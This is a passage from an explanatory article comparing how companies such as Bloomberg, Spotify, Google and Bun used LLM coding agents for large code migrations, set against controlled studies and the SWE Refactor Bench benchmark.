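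The low merge rates understate the benefit, because these migrations had no deadline and many owners never looked at the changes. Owners rejected a Python change in 51 repositories. In 34 of these, they later did the migration themselves, and in 14 of those 34 they reused most of the agent's work. But most of the remaining effort went into reviewing and deploying the changes, and narrower workers do not reduce that effort.

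Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* shows how limits on access can deprive an agent of context. The company was replacing two datasets that about 1,800 data-processing programs used directly. To restrict what could go wrong, it gave its agent no way to look up outside documents or the datasets' structure. The first prompt came from a guide for human engineers and left gaps, so the agent guessed which old fields corresponded to which new ones, often wrongly. Results improved once the team put every correspondence in a table. Where a field needed human judgement, the agent left it alone and added a comment with a link to the guide.

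This worked for two of the three programming frameworks. Programs in the third varied so much that no prompt could cover them all, and the team gave up on automating them. The agent produced 240 pull requests, but few of the repositories had tests, so their owners had to check the changes by hand. Spotify has since begun work on letting the agent read documents before it edits code, which will give it more context and widen its read access.

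Google's earlier system gave its model the fewest privileges. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes 39 migrations that widened ID numbers from 32 to 64 bits, because 32-bit numbers run out at about 2.1 billion. One migration of this kind had taken about two years by hand. In Google's system, a search tool found the places that might need changing. The model received one complete file and returned its proposed edits as text. Other software applied the edits, compiled the code and ran the tests, and then a developer and the code's owners reviewed the result.

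Three developers submitted 595 changes this way over twelve months. The model generated 74 percent of them, and people then edited about half of those. The developers estimated that the system halved the time a migration took, but they had helped shape the system and nobody timed the work.

### Controlled tests

None of these companies gave the same migration to a single agent for comparison, so their results don't show that splitting the work helped. Experiments that make this comparison are less favourable to splitting. In Ben Amor and colleagues' *RefactorPlatform* tests of September 2026, mentioned earlier, the single agent with the good search index completed 86 of the 100 tasks, while the agent that could delegate completed 66.

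Delegation does not account for all of that difference. The second agent decided whether to delegate. It delegated on 81 tasks and completed 57 of them, but it completed only 9 of the 19 it worked on alone. Ten of its 34 failures therefore involved no subagents. Those tasks may have been harder, or something else in the set-up may have reduced its success.

*When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) compared refactoring with a single prompt to refactoring with several cooperating agents, and found no significant difference in the main measures of risk across 705 matched pairs. Five models refactored 150 Java files both ways, with the same information about the rest of the repository. Of all 1,455 refactored files, 7.3 percent broke at least one detected caller elsewhere in the repository.

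The most demanding test is *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, August 2026). It contains 20 migrations of real open-source projects, such as rewriting a C library in Rust. Each run was one attempt by one model, with 6 to 30 hours to finish and no network access. The benchmark shows how often a migration succeeds when nobody has prepared a process for it, but it does not compare one agent with several.

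A second model first checks that the code has really migrated, since returning the original program would pass any test of behaviour. The result must then pass every one of the project's hidden checks, or it scores zero. Finally, six other agents have an hour each to find a difference between the old and new programs. If *s* of them find nothing, the score is

40 + 60 × *s*/6

out of 100. Hong and colleagues ran eight models in 26 configurations, for 520 runs in total.

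| Type of migration | Runs that really migrated | Of those, runs that passed every hidden check | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build tools | 80.8% | 54.0% | 31.4 |
| Operating platform | 57.7% | 37.8% | 17.2 |
| Framework | 72.5% | 18.9% | 12.0 |
| Programming language | 54.9% | 12.0% | 5.6 |

Of the 520 runs, 340 actually migrated the code. Of these, 58 percent passed at least 99 percent of the checks, but only 26 percent passed them all. Small failures can matter to users. In one website migration, four models failed only one of 21,769 checks, but they had changed the form of the site's addresses, which would have broken every bookmark. The six agents found faults in 60 of the 88 runs that passed every check, so only 28 of the 520 runs, or 5.4 percent, got through all three stages.

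### Why the results differ

The type of migration explains some of the contrast. Bloomberg had more success with build files than with Python packaging, and agents also did best on build tools in *SWE Refactor Bench*. But the Bun migration was a language rewrite, the category where agents did worst in the benchmark, so its success must have other causes.

The most important difference is probably access to the tests. Bun's agents could see every failure and keep working until they had fixed it, while the benchmark's agents never saw the checks that decided their score. When Bun's port first ran on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed, almost a quarter of the total, so it would have scored zero on a benchmark that stopped there.

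The standards also differ. Bun's port still had 19 regressions after passing all its tests. A company can fix regressions later, but *SWE Refactor Bench* penalizes any that its checks reveal. The benchmark might also have rejected the port for being too literal. In one task, five runs passed every check but scored zero because their Rust copied the structure of the C original, including its manual memory management. Sumner wanted a literal port as a first step, and about 4 percent of Bun's Rust code is in `unsafe` blocks, where the programmer is responsible for some of the safety that the compiler normally guarantees.

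People also put a lot of work into the successful migrations. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, and he spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and correcting the process. Gergely writes that repeating the port would require an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely strong test suite and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens. Ben Amor and colleagues' results support giving agents detailed instructions. Their agent with the good index completed 86 percent of tasks when the prompt explained what to change, where and how, 74 percent when the prompt left out how, and 56 percent when the request was vague.

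The budgets were very different too. The best configuration in *SWE Refactor Bench*, Claude Opus 5 at a high setting, cost an average of $74.90 per task, or about 0.2 cents per line of original code. Bun cost about 31 cents per line. The comparison is rough, because changing a build tool leaves most lines unchanged, but it suggests that Bun's budget allowed far more reviewing and repair. The models also differed. Sumner did much of the port with Claude Fable 5, which the benchmark did not test. The *RefactorPlatform* comparison of one agent with several used only a mid-range model.

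How the work was split may matter as much as the model. In the companies' migrations, people divided the work beforehand, usually into one file or one repository per worker, and ordinary code could assign the pieces. The agent in *RefactorPlatform* had to decide how to divide each task itself. A fair test of splitting would give the same migration, rulebook and budget to one agent and to a team with a fixed division of work, and none of these studies did that.

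Finally, companies choose which migrations to write about. Anthropic's guide says the worst outcome is now deleting the branch and trying again, and few companies publish accounts of failed attempts. Bloomberg tried its approach in five areas and reports on the two that grew into large campaigns. Within those two, however, Corchero and colleagues counted nearly every pull request, including those nobody answered. A company with many teams should therefore expect results closer to Bloomberg's than to Bun's, at least for work without a deadline.
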